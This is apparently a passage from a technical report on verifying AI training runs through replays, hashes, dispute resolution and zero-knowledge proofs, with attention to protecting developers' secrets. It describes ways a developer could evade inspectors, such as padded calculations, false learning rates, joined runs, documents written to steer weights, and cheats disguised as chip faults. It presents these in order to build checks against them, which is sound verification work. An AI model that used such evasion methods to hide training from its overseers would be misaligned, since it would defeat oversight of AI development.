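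The order of the second and third rows is close to a guess. Tasks and graders come second because a segment contains a larger share of them than of the pre-training data, and because few have public equivalents. If better pre-training data explains as much progress as Millidge believes, pre-training data should come second instead. Both items could be worth more than the weights to a rival whose model is already as good, since they would also help with its next model.

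Kernels and layout are worth more to a rival than architecture because rivals can find more published architectures than complete systems for running thousands of chips efficiently. A single important architectural discovery could reverse that order, and so could a replay that uses the inspector's own software instead of the developer's kernels.

The table ranks items by how much damage a leak would do, not by how likely a leak is. An inspector could memorise a learning rate after one glance at a screen, but not 2 TB of weights. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Several items from the lower half of the table may therefore leak before any weights do.

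## Inputs that can be left out, replaced or disguised

Before a developer keeps an item out of the replay cluster, it has to check whether the segment still reproduces without the item and whether a match still supports the claim that the inspector is checking. In an extreme case, which Choi and colleagues mention as an easy false record, a developer could declare that its finished weights were the random starting weights and that no training took place. With no steps to re-execute, the replay would match perfectly but support no claim about training.

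Whether an inspector needs an input depends partly on the claim being checked. The names of the data sources don't affect the arithmetic, so an inspector can reproduce a segment without them. They are also unnecessary for checking a limit on total computing, but an inspector needs them to check a ban on text from a certain source.

### What can stay outside

Rejected documents, filters and trials of other mixtures pass both tests for most claims about a run. An inspector rarely needs the filter even to check a claim about filtering. To find out whether the developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens, for example, the inspector can search the text that remained. Failed experiments are a partial exception because they used chip time, and an inspector may want to account for all of the developer's chip time. The developer can declare these experiments as separate runs and still leave them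 out of this replay.

Source names are more useful to the inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could show that a random sample of its data has a legitimate origin by giving each text's position in a public dataset or asking the supplier to confirm the origin. This helps rule out documents that someone wrote to steer the weights. The developer would have to name sources only for the sampled texts. If 1 percent of the documents had a false origin, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. Someone could still plant a message in a public dataset in advance. Using only old datasets would make that harder, but might also make the model worse.

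A replay needs only the segment's own data, because the starting checkpoint already contains the effects of earlier data. For the same reason, a developer that supplied only the segment's data could have trained on anything before it. The hashed seed ties the rest of the data to the run without revealing the text, but the memorization test requires text from every segment. A 1 percent sample of the example run is 200 billion tokens, more than three times the total in thirty replayed segments, so the tests for uniqueness can bring more text into the cluster than the replays do.

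The developer can also leave out the full schedule and supply only the segment's values, though someone who can read consecutive states can recover many of these values. Choi and colleagues warn that a developer could hide an attack by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, which would shrink a suspicious change in the weights. Replaying that segment would probably expose the false rate. If no replay covers it, an inspector with the full schedule could at least compare the reported rate with the size of the change. To prevent later edits, the developer can put each segment's values into the hash tree at the start and reveal them only for the segments drawn.

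### Replacing the recorded end checkpoint

In an exact replay, the developer can supply a hash of the end checkpoint instead of the checkpoint itself. In the example run, this replaces a 12 TB file with 32 bytes. The hash saves transport and storage but provides little secrecy, because the replay recreates the checkpoint anyway.

A hash can't replace the end checkpoint if the replay only has to match it within a tolerance. Changing one bit of a file gives an unrelated hash, so two different hashes don't show whether the files differ by a rounding error or by a whole training run. The gradient comparison in OVIG also needs the recorded end weights.

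Even in an exact replay, comparing hashes doesn't show the inspector how large a difference is. One faulty chip in an honest run would produce the same mismatch as fraud. If the developer had recorded a hash after every step, the inspector could at least find the step where the two runs diverged. A hundred hashes take up only 3.2 KB, although computing them would slow the original run somewhat.

The starting checkpoint has no comparable substitute, because the machine has to calculate with it. The exception is the first segment, whose starting weights come from a random-number generator, so the developer can supply a short seed and the rule for scaling the numbers instead.

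### Two versions of the program

When the replay only has to match within a tolerance, the developer can replace its fast kernels with a slower reference program. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer may have to submit two versions of its code. The inspector checks the first for hidden behaviour, so its parts should be separate and easy to read. The second runs at the speed the developer claims for the original, and the inspector uses it to account for the computing power used.

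The second version matters because the same training can take very different amounts of chip time. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one way of accounting for it:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chip's peak rate that the program achieves. At 37 percent, the example run explains about 4.5 million chip-hours.

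Suppose the developer submits only the readable version, which reaches 10 percent. If the inspector assumes the original run had the same speed, the declared run appears to have used 16.7 million chip-hours. The developer could then use the 12.2 million chip-hours that the run didn't need for undeclared work, enough for 2.7 more runs of the same size.

An inspector without the fast program could instead assume a high utilization, as Baker and colleagues recommend for safety. At an assumed 60 percent, the run accounts for only 2.8 million of the 4.5 million chip-hours, and an honest developer would have to explain the rest another way. Withholding the fast program therefore protects valuable kernels but may leave the developer under suspicion.

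The readable version also helps inspectors detect padding. A developer could declare a program that includes calculations with no effect on the result, skip them in the real run, and use the chip time for something else. A replay would still match. Baker and colleagues propose using a compiler and an AI model to look for such calculations, and they appear to regard this as one of the harder problems in accounting for computing.

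### Renumbering the tokens

A developer can disguise the text by changing the numbers that stand for the tokens. Suppose "the cat sat" is normally written as 1, 2, 3, and the developer secretly renumbers the tokens so that it becomes 3, 1, 2. The developer also moves the first row of the embedding table to third place and the other two rows up by one. When the machine looks up token 3, it gets the same vector for "the" as before.

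The developer has to reorder the output table in the same way, along with the optimizer's averages for both tables and anything else with one entry per token, such as DeepSeek-V4's fixed table for choosing experts. The model then gives the correct next token the same probability as before, so the loss is the same, and each row gets the same update in its new position. Mathematically, the segment ends at the original checkpoint with some rows in a different order.

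In practice, the new order can change the rounding, because the machine adds up terms for the whole vocabulary when it calculates probabilities. The reordered end checkpoint would also not match a hash of the original. A developer can avoid both problems by using the secret numbering from the start of the original run.

The numbering is a simple substitution cipher, so it preserves token frequencies. In English text, the most common number probably stands for a comma or "the". It is less clear how much more an attacker can recover this way. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, tested frequency matching on a renumbered medical dataset. When the attacker had another part of the same dataset for comparison, the right token was among the 100 best guesses for 16.5 percent of tokens. With a general public corpus,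 the figure was 1 percent. In *AlienLM* (2026), which counted correct matches more strictly, frequency matching recovered fewer than 0.01 percent of tokens. Only a handful of extremely common tokens had recognisable frequencies.

These results concern text that a user sends to a remote model. A thief in a replay cluster would have more information, including the weights and 2 billion tokens in their original order. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embedding rows, so the thief could try to match the pattern of similarities between rows to the pattern in an open model. Neither set of frequency tests covers this attack.

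Lin and colleagues' system hides the numbering by adding noise to the weights. They tested an attack that matches the disguised weights with an undisguised copy of the same model. With half the recommended noise on the embedding table, the attack recovered more than 30 percent of tokens. A thief would not normally have an undisguised copy of an unreleased model, but might have a closely related model if the developer started from an open one, as Cursor did.

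Noise is much less useful in a replay, because it changes the starting point of the calculation. It would make an exact match impossible and use up part of any permitted tolerance. According to *DeepInvert* (2026), designers usually combine renumbering with further disguises. A developer preparing a replay can use fewer of these, so renumbering is at best a second barrier in case the cluster leaks.

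Renumbering the tokens mainly hides the meaning of the data from the inspector. Baker and colleagues list several ways to audit data, and most of them require readable text. Without knowing the numbering, the inspector can't use an AI model to look for cyberattack instructions in the text, or a reference model to measure how ordinary the text is. Frequency analysis still works in part, because each token appears as often as it did before renumbering. Data that secretly encode a list of weights would therefore still have an unusual distribution.

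The developer could decode a few documents for the inspector, but it should commit beforehand to the key that matches numbers to words. Otherwise, it could swap a few words in the key and make a text about a pathogen read like one about a harmless bacterium.

### Reordering the hidden units

Inside each layer, the model calculates intermediate values, called hidden units, and combines them to get the layer's output. Suppose the input is 3. One hidden unit multiplies it by 2 and contributes five times the result, or 30. Another multiplies it by 1 and contributes −4 times the result, or −12. The output is 18. Swapping the two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights gives −12 + 30, which is also 18.

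Choi and colleagues point out that ordinary training preserves this symmetry. If the developer reorders the units in the starting checkpoint, training produces the original final weights with the units in the same new order. The units in a single MiniMax-M2 expert, which has an inner width of 1,536, can be ordered in more than 10⁴²⁰⁰ ways. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, proved a similar result for reordering the values that transformers pass from layer to layer.

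The enormous number of possible orders provides almost no protection, because a thief does not have to find the original one. The reordered model gives the same answers and can be trained further in the same way. Xu and colleagues present reordering as a way to stop an untrusted cloud service from using a model, but the owner keeps the first and last parts of the model in their design. A replay cluster needs those parts to calculate the loss, so anyone who copied its memory would get a complete working model.

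Reordering can also prevent an exact replay. It changes the order in which the machine adds the units' contributions, and random choices, such as which connections to switch off, could affect different units. In the 4-bit format MXFP4, it can change which 32 numbers share a scale, and therefore the stored values, unless the developer moves whole blocks. Reordering also makes the starting weights harder for the inspector to check, because they no longer match the generator's output position by position. A developer gains too little from this disguise to justify these problems.

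### What uniqueness costs in disclosure

A replay exposes a few segments in full. Many of the tests for uniqueness instead require a small amount of information from every segment, because if the record is false in only one place, such as the join between two training runs, a random sample of segments would probably miss it.

Baker and colleagues compiled a list of constraints that could help to rule out false records. The last column of the table gives what each one would require beyond the replay itself:

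| Constraint | False record that it makes harder | Further disclosure to the cluster or inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Training that began from a finished model | Seed, generator and scaling rule |
| Random data order | Documents written or arranged to steer the weights | A hash of every document, plus text and checkpoints for the statistical test |
| Limit on spare computing | A second history calculated on undeclared chips | Number of chips, their hours of use and the fast program |
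| Reproducible intermediate values | Code that reaches the right weights by another route | Values from inside the model, recorded during the run |
| Reproducible optimizer states | False averages saved with correct weights | Optimizer state at both ends |
| Values logged by chips or network devices | A history invented after the run | The logged values and the layout |
| Fixed times or order | A record revised afterwards | Hashes sent during the run |
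| Smooth weight changes | Joined runs and large additions of data | The distance between every two neighbouring checkpoints |
| Memorization of recent data | Invented checkpoints | A sample of text from every segment, and all the checkpoints |
| Scaling trends | Checkpoints that are too good or too bad for the declared training | Loss, model size and token count |
| Varied gradients | A loss that pulls the weights towards a fixed target | A sample of gradients |
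| Expected response to changes | Code that ignores its declared inputs | Extra replays with altered inputs |
| Standard program structure | Code that copies in finished weights | A readable program |

Checking that the weights change smoothly is among the tests that need the least computation, because it uses one number per segment, the distance the weights moved. This check revealed the large addition of web text to a GPT-2 segment. It also revealed an addition of only 5 percent when Choi and colleagues used text from GitHub, a site for sharing program code. A developer could avoid a visible jump by adding the same amount of data to every segment, which would raise the distance for all of them, so the inspector still has to replay some random segments to find the normal distance.

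Shavit suggests that the developer could disclose these distances and prove cryptographically that they are correct, without revealing the checkpoints. Because the distances usually shrink with the learning rate, ten thousand of them would probably show when the final phase began and roughly how steeply the rate fell during it.

Intermediate values take up far more space and are more sensitive. In a model that passes 8,000 values per token from layer to layer, the output of one layer for one segment takes up 32 TB at 2 bytes per value. The developer could record only samples, or only hashes if the replay is exact. When Lin and colleagues protected a model with embedding noise alone, an attacker recovered 87 percent of the tokens from its attention scores. A log of intermediate values could therefore be as sensitive as the text, at least if its reader knows the model well enough.

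Chips can log values that reveal very little by themselves. In Shavit's proposal, trusted software on each chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random times. The hash shows that those weights existed during the run but doesn't reveal them. Checking the hash requires identifying which part of the model the chip held, so the developer can't withhold the layout from the cluster. If the replay isn't exact, the cluster also needs the original weights to measure the difference.

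Scaling trends relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training. If a declared run with 50 billion active weights performs like a much smaller one, some of the declared computing may not have happened. Baker and colleagues warn that these trends are imprecise and may hold only in a limited range. This check would also reveal the loss curve for the whole run, which a rival could use to judge how efficient the developer's methods are.

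A developer can't always know which of these items an inspector will ask for. Shavit notes that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, because developers have to commit to their records before learning how inspectors will check them. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could save programs and analyze them later with better methods. The developer should therefore keep the complete record, even if most of it never enters a cluster.

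### How the answer depends on the rule

A ceiling on total computing allows the developer to withhold the most. The inspector needs the number of active weights and tokens but has little reason to read the text, so renumbered tokens are acceptable. But the starting weights are crucial. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations and a developer trains for twice as long as in the example run, using 1.2 × 10²⁵. It could report two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ and claim that the second was a separate run that started from the first one's final weights. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator with a short seed.

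Under a ceiling, a dishonest developer wants the declared run to look small. If the inspector is also searching for undeclared work, the developer has a reason to make the run look large, because a larger declared run explains more chip time. The inspector then has to rule out both hidden training and padded calculations, so the fast program matters again.

To check rules on data content, an inspector needs readable text, but much less of it than a replay uses. If forbidden material makes up 0.1 percent of the documents, a random sample of 3,000 will include some of it about 95 percent of the time. By comparison, one segment of the example run contains 2 million documents. The inspector can choose the sample from the committed hashes for the whole run, and the developer can then decode just those documents.

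A sample of declared documents can't reveal undeclared ones. A developer that trains on banned text will leave it out of its record, so the inspector depends on the tests for uniqueness, which can miss small additions. When a rule requires certain data, such as safety examples, the more likely fraud is to declare the data without training on it. The inspector can test for that with the declared text and the checkpoints.

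A rule on the training method, such as a limit on the share of reinforcement-learning steps, mainly concerns the program, so the developer can keep the documents disguised. But if the rule restricts what the developer may reward, the inspector has to see the grader.

Some rules combine several properties. Shavit's example is a rule that a model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on programming must score below a set level on a benchmark. To check compliance, the inspector would need the training method, the amount of computing, the final weights and a way to give the model readable test questions. A developer that had renumbered the tokens would have to give the cluster the key to the numbering for that test.

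The table covers a pre-training segment, except in the row on graders and environments:

| Item | Needed for faithfulness? | Needed for uniqueness? | Possible substitute | What the check loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Yes | A seed, for the first segment only | Nothing, if the generator is public |
| Starting optimizer state | Yes | Yes | None, except zeros at the start of the run | Nothing at the start of the run |
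| Recorded end checkpoint | For comparison | Yes, for tests across the whole run | A hash, in an exact replay | The size of any difference |
| Token numbers in the segment | Yes | Yes | Renumbered tokens | Most checks on content |
| Data outside the segment | No | Yes | Hashes and a small sample | Small additions and omissions |
| Source names | No | Helpful | Names for sampled documents only | The origin of the other documents |
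| Filters and rejected documents | No | No | None necessary | The reasons for the selection |
| Failed experiments | No | Only to account for chip time | Separate declarations | Details of the experiments |
| Full schedule | Only the values in the segment | Helpful | Committed values, revealed when drawn | Unusual values in other segments |
| Architecture and loss | Yes | Yes | A readable program that does the same calculation | Evidence of the original speed |
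| Fast kernels and layout | Usually, in an exact replay | To account for chip time or match chip logs | A slower program, within tolerance | The exact match and the check on chip time |
| Graders and environments | Not for repeating updates only | Yes | Logged advantages | Evidence of what the developer rewarded |

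## Letting the machine use what the inspector does not see

A replay machine needs the weights, the data and the program, but inspectors only need a result they can rely on. Choi and colleagues do not separate the machine's access from the inspector's, because they assume the developer trusts the inspector with everything. That assumption might be reasonable if the inspector is a regulator bound by secrecy laws, but hardly if it is a rival state. Shavit designed a procedure in which the inspector never handles the files.

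### A sealed replay

The procedure builds on the hashes that the developer submits during training. It has four steps:

1. The inspector chooses the segments to check and anything else the check requires, such as a random sample of the data.
2. The inspector gives the hashes of the chosen inputs to the trusted cluster, and the developer loads the inputs themselves.
3. The cluster confirms that the inputs match the hashes and replays the segment.
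4. The cluster reports "passed" or "failed".

After a pass, the inspector can use the same cluster to check compliance with the rules, for example by running an agreed benchmark on the final weights.

The inspector has to trust that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer has to trust that it leaks nothing and keeps no permanent copy. Shavit suggests that a third party could maintain the cluster, or both sides could oversee it together. As a precedent, he mentions the US Census Bureau's secured centres, where researchers work with sensitive data.

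When everything works, the inspector has the hashes, the verdicts and the answers to the agreed tests. Shavit concludes that the developer has disclosed no training data, weights or hyperparameters. The developer has not disclosed the files themselves, but an inspector could still infer some of their contents. For instance, the running time helps reveal the number of active weights.

The tests can reveal more than whether the run passed. Thirty verdicts carry at most 30 bits, while the example model's 16-bit weights contain 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so nobody could extract the weights this way. But an inspector who could run any yes-or-no program could identify the learning rate among 1,000 candidates with ten questions, because each answer can halve the remaining candidates. One question would reveal whether the data included a particular book.

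Both sides should therefore agree in advance on the programs and the exact form of their output. They might allow one word per segment and benchmark scores rounded to whole percentages. The cluster could also release its results at a fixed time, so the inspector doesn't learn how long the replay took.

Rival states may not trust the same chips, because neither can easily prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Each side could supply its own machines, and the cluster would release a result only when their outputs matched. A small, simple device could make the final comparison, so the machines doing the arithmetic never receive the recorded end weights. A compromised machine then couldn't pass the check by copying the expected answer. The developer could also relay every outgoing message through its own equipment, which would remove signals hidden in the messages' timing.

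### What a failed match forces open

In Shavit's procedure, a failed match leads to an investigation, but he does not specify what the investigators may examine. The two sides should agree on this beforehand, because some honest runs will fail to match.

One cause is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, the example run, which takes about 4.5 million chip-hours, would have 45 to 450 events. If each one changed the result of a different segment, 0.45 to 4.5 percent of the segments would fail an exact replay. An inspector who drew 30 segments at random would then have a 13 to 75 percent chance of picking at least one of these, even if the developer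 had done nothing wrong. A replay that allowed some tolerance would probably accept many of them.

A sensible investigation would start with the steps that expose least:

| Step | What it could establish | What people newly see |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the replay on other machines | Whether the cluster made an error | Another verdict |
| Compare hashes for every training step | Where the results first differ | The number of that step |
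| Replay neighbouring segments | Whether the problem is isolated | More verdicts |
| Re-execute one disputed operation | Which result is wrong | Possibly that operation's inputs |
| Interview the engineers | Whether they knew of faults or late changes | Whatever the engineers disclose |
| Read the code, settings and logs | Whether the program differed from the declared one | Much of what the developer wanted to hide |

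Baker and colleagues include interviews among their six layers of verification because inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. They are unsure how effective interviews would be, since that depends on how well accomplices can lie.

Inspectors could read the code inside the sealed facility and leave without notes, but they would still remember some of it. The last step therefore mainly risks exposing the architecture, the schedules and the engineering methods.

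A developer's refusal to go further could count against it. Shavit would treat refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit, and Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define it as a procedural violation. The pressure to cooperate gives a hostile inspector a reason to cause mismatches deliberately. Letting the developer's own machines check each mismatch would make that harder.

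Even a full investigation may not find the cause. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling random corruption from deliberate changes as an unsolved problem, and warn that a sophisticated cheat could disguise its changes as ordinary faults. An inspector can infer little about intent from a single wrong number. Several failures that all affected safety training would be much more suspicious than as many failures scattered across the run.

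### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, settles disputes between hired trainers who report different results for the same job. A referee with too little computing power to repeat the training can still identify the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. In an inspection, the two conflicting results would be the developer's record and the cluster's replay.

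The referee first looks for the training step where the two sides diverged. Each side sends hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the last one on which they agree. Both sides then re-execute the stretch after it with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat this until only one step remains. If every round divides the disputed stretch into N parts, each side re-executes this fraction of the job:

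1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 20 parts, this is about 5 percent of the job, and with 100 parts it is about 1 percent.

The referee then searches within that step for the first operation where the two sides disagree. Each side lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. Suppose the first operation produces (−1, 3) on both sides and the second replaces negative numbers with zero. The cluster gets (0, 3), but the developer recorded (0, 7). The referee runs the second operation, gets (0, 3), and rules against the developer's record. It can ignore later disagreements because they may follow from this one.

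Often the referee doesn't have to compute anything. If the two sides list different operations, it compares them with the declared model. If they disagree about an input, the hashes show which version came from the starting checkpoint or from an earlier operation. When the referee does have to compute an operation, it uses about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

This search requires results that match bit for bit, which Verde's reproducible operators provide. With ordinary software, harmless rounding differences could make the two sides' results diverge almost immediately, and the search would stop there. The search therefore cannot explain why a replay failed a check that allows a tolerance.

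An honest developer also has trouble finding a one-off chip error. The error will probably not recur when the developer re-executes the segment, so the new hashes will match the cluster's and differ from the developer's own record. To find the error, the developer needs hashes saved during the original run. Arun and colleagues took about 15 seconds to hash the weights and Adam state of a model with 8 billion weights on one processor. At that rate, hashing the example model would take about half an hour per step, so the developer would have to spread the work over many chips.

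### What one operation exposes

Verde was not built for secrecy. The referee already has the model's design, starting weights and training data. In a confidential inspection, the referee could receive only the disputed operation, but its inputs may still be sensitive:

| Disputed operation | Inputs the referee needs | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up tokens | Token numbers and rows of the embedding table | The text, given the vocabulary |
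| Multiplying by a weight matrix | The matrix and the values entering it | Part of the model, its width, perhaps some text |
| Attention | Queries, keys and token contents | The number of heads, perhaps some text |
| Loss | Predictions and correct tokens | The text and how much each token counts |
| Weight update | Weights, gradients, averages and settings | The learning rate and weight decay |

Suppose the example model has an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix. Its 64 million weights make up less than 0.01 percent of the model and take up 128 MB at 2 bytes each. Leaking them would do far less damage than leaking a checkpoint. For an operation on the learning rate, however, leaking a few bytes may reveal the whole secret.

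Arun and colleagues note that the referee can divide a large operation into smaller ones. Each entry in the matrix multiplication's output depends on 8,000 weights and 8,000 incoming values, or 32 KB. The two sides could then compare partial sums, and thirteen rounds of halving would reduce the dispute to one multiplication and one addition, with three input numbers.

An ordinary hash of a single 16-bit number does not hide the number. There are only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could hash them all and find the match. The developer would have to attach a long random number to each value before hashing it.

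A ruling on one operation shows which side was wrong at the first point of disagreement. It does not show that the rest of the record is correct, and it does not test anything the two sides agree on. For example, if the developer declared a loss that pulls the weights towards targets hidden in the data, the cluster would perform the same operations and find no error. Checking a random operation when there is no dispute establishes even less, because if one operation in 100,000 is false, a single check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

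### Re-executing a kernel from network traffic

Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange. Developers could add some versions to existing clusters, although the strongest would require redesigned hardware next to the chips. If a tap captured a kernel along with its inputs and outputs, the trusted cluster could re-execute that kernel alone.

The tapped values would be better evidence than the developer's own log, because the developer could not invent them after the run. But the cluster would have to hold the kernel, which can be more valuable to a rival than the numbers it processes. The kernel's inputs are often intermediate values from the model, so they could also reveal weights or text.

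Usable captures may be rare. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that taps between servers do not capture the traffic within a server. Even between servers, the traffic often consists of partly summed gradients, and its layout depends on the communication software's settings. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to verify from such traffic that a cluster executed only the declared work, including the kernels.

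Checking that a kernel ran correctly does not show what the work was for, because the same matrix multiplication occurs in permitted and forbidden training. To connect it to the declared segment, the inspector has to trace where the inputs came from and where the output went, which again requires a record of the surrounding operations.

### Proving a calculation without showing its inputs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can convince the inspector that a calculation is correct without showing its inputs. The inspector holds hashes of the inputs and the claimed result. The developer produces a short file, the proof, which nobody could feasibly produce for a false result. The proof reveals nothing about the inputs beyond the truth of the claim, in the sense that someone who knew the random challenges in advance could create a file that looks the same without having the inputs.

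If the developer supplied a proof that the arithmetic was correct, all the sensitive files could stay on its own machines, and neither side would need a trusted cluster to check it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the original program. For a network with 125 million weights, they report that proving one training step takes about 15 minutes.

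Baker and colleagues gave an even less favourable assessment in 2025. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's group estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times for training and reported that the architecture would no longer be secret. At that overhead, proving the whole example run would raise the computing cost from $9 million to $4.5 trillion, and proving only thirty segments would cost about $13.5 billion.

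Rounding is one reason that proving training is hard. With exact numbers, an inspector can check a matrix multiplication much faster than repeating it. To check that C is the product of A and B, the inspector picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The correct product C has the rows (3, 2) and (7, 4). With r = (1, 2), both sides of the equation give (7, 15). If the developer changes the 4 in C to a 5, the right side becomes (7, 17) and the test fails. For matrices with 8,000 rows and columns, recomputing the product takes about 2,700 times as many multiplications as this test.

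AI chips round the two sides of the equation differently, so the test can reject a correct result. Earlier proof systems avoided this by converting the model to exact arithmetic, but their proofs covered a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

### A proposal for hidden training specifications

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a sample of the actual calculation, including its rounding. Before training, the developer commits to a private specification of the training step, the starting weights and the dataset. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while taps between the servers hash the network traffic. Once the hashes are fixed, the inspector chooses steps and individual numbers at random.

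The developer then re-executes the chosen parts on its own chips and gives the values to a public proof program. The program checks that the values match the earlier hashes and that each sampled operation gives the recorded result. Because the program reads the architecture from the private specification, it works for different models. The inspector sees only a hash of the specification, but can still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model from public information.

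The program can also keep a running total of the operations used in each step. If the developer commits to a ceiling at the start, the program will not produce a valid proof once the total exceeds it. This would suit a rule that limits total computing.

The default sample is 4,605 numbers from each result. If a fraction f of the numbers is false, the chance of missing all of them is:

(1 − f)⁴⁶⁰⁵

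The chance that the sample misses every false item is about 10⁻²⁰ when 1 percent of items are false, but about 63 percent when only one in 10,000 is. The hashes and taps may expose some changes that the sample misses, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal limit on what a clever developer could gain from small changes.

They estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million run, mostly from making training repeatable. They measured a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent with a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips, and the slowdown grew with the length of the text. Splitting individual matrices among chips would add more until someone writes a suitable communication kernel. The proofs would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the run.

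The older estimate is for proving the training itself, while the new one relies on checking samples, so these figures do not mean that proofs have become 100,000 times cheaper. Proving a sample of one full step would still take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, compared with an average of $1,000 to train a step in the 100,000-step run used for the estimate.

The estimate may also be too low for large batches. It assumes 2,048 tokens in each matrix calculation, but in the example run, the gradient for a matrix that every token passes through is a sum over 20 million tokens. Checking one entry of that gradient in full would take nearly 10,000 times as many operations as the estimate assumes. The inspector could check smaller portions of the batch, but the proof would then cover less of the step.

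### Scope and open problems

The proposal covers dense pre-training, in which every token uses all the weights. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (such as the example model), reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic within a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these without redesigning the scheme. For reinforcement learning, they recommend starting with graders that follow fixed rules, since a learned grader would need a proof of its own training.

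They list 13 open problems and consider three of them critical:

- Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. Their target is a model with at least 1 million weights. If this turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.
- The backward pass of attention needs a faster repeatable kernel. Current repeatable versions slow this operation by 23 to 82 percent, and the goal is less than 5 percent.
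- The communication software needs a stable format that links the bytes on the network to the numbers in the training record.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if there is coordinated progress in cryptography, hardware and machine learning. The central proof has not yet been demonstrated, so the date is better read as a target than as a forecast.

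### Comparing the options

| Method | What people see | What the checking machine holds | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open replay | Any file the inspector requests | The whole segment | The replay | Tested on small models |
| Sealed replay | Hashes, verdicts and agreed test results | The whole segment | The replay and a secure cluster | The shared clusters still have to be built |
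| Dispute over one operation | Hashes and possibly that operation's inputs | One operation, after a full replay elsewhere | Repeatable software and some re-execution | Tested on single chips with 32-bit arithmetic |
| One captured kernel | A verdict, if the check is sealed | The kernel and its data | Taps and analysis of the traffic | The taps and the analysis need more research |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes, proofs and the model's rough size | Only hashes and proofs, while the developer keeps the inputs | An estimated 2 to 10 percent of training, plus proofs | Proof of concept by about 2029, if the open problems are solved |

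Sealed replay is the most practical of the confidential methods because it uses ordinary training software and works with any architecture the cluster can run. But the developer has to bring complete checkpoints into a shared facility, which is a risk. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that risk, so they would be most valuable to states that cannot agree on a cluster.

The developer has to decide before training starts whether to support a search for one disputed operation or a zero-knowledge proof, because both depend on repeatable arithmetic and on hashes saved during the run. A developer that trains with ordinary software and saves only checkpoints can still offer a sealed replay within tolerance. If that replay fails, investigators will have fewer ways to find the cause without reading the developer's code and data.
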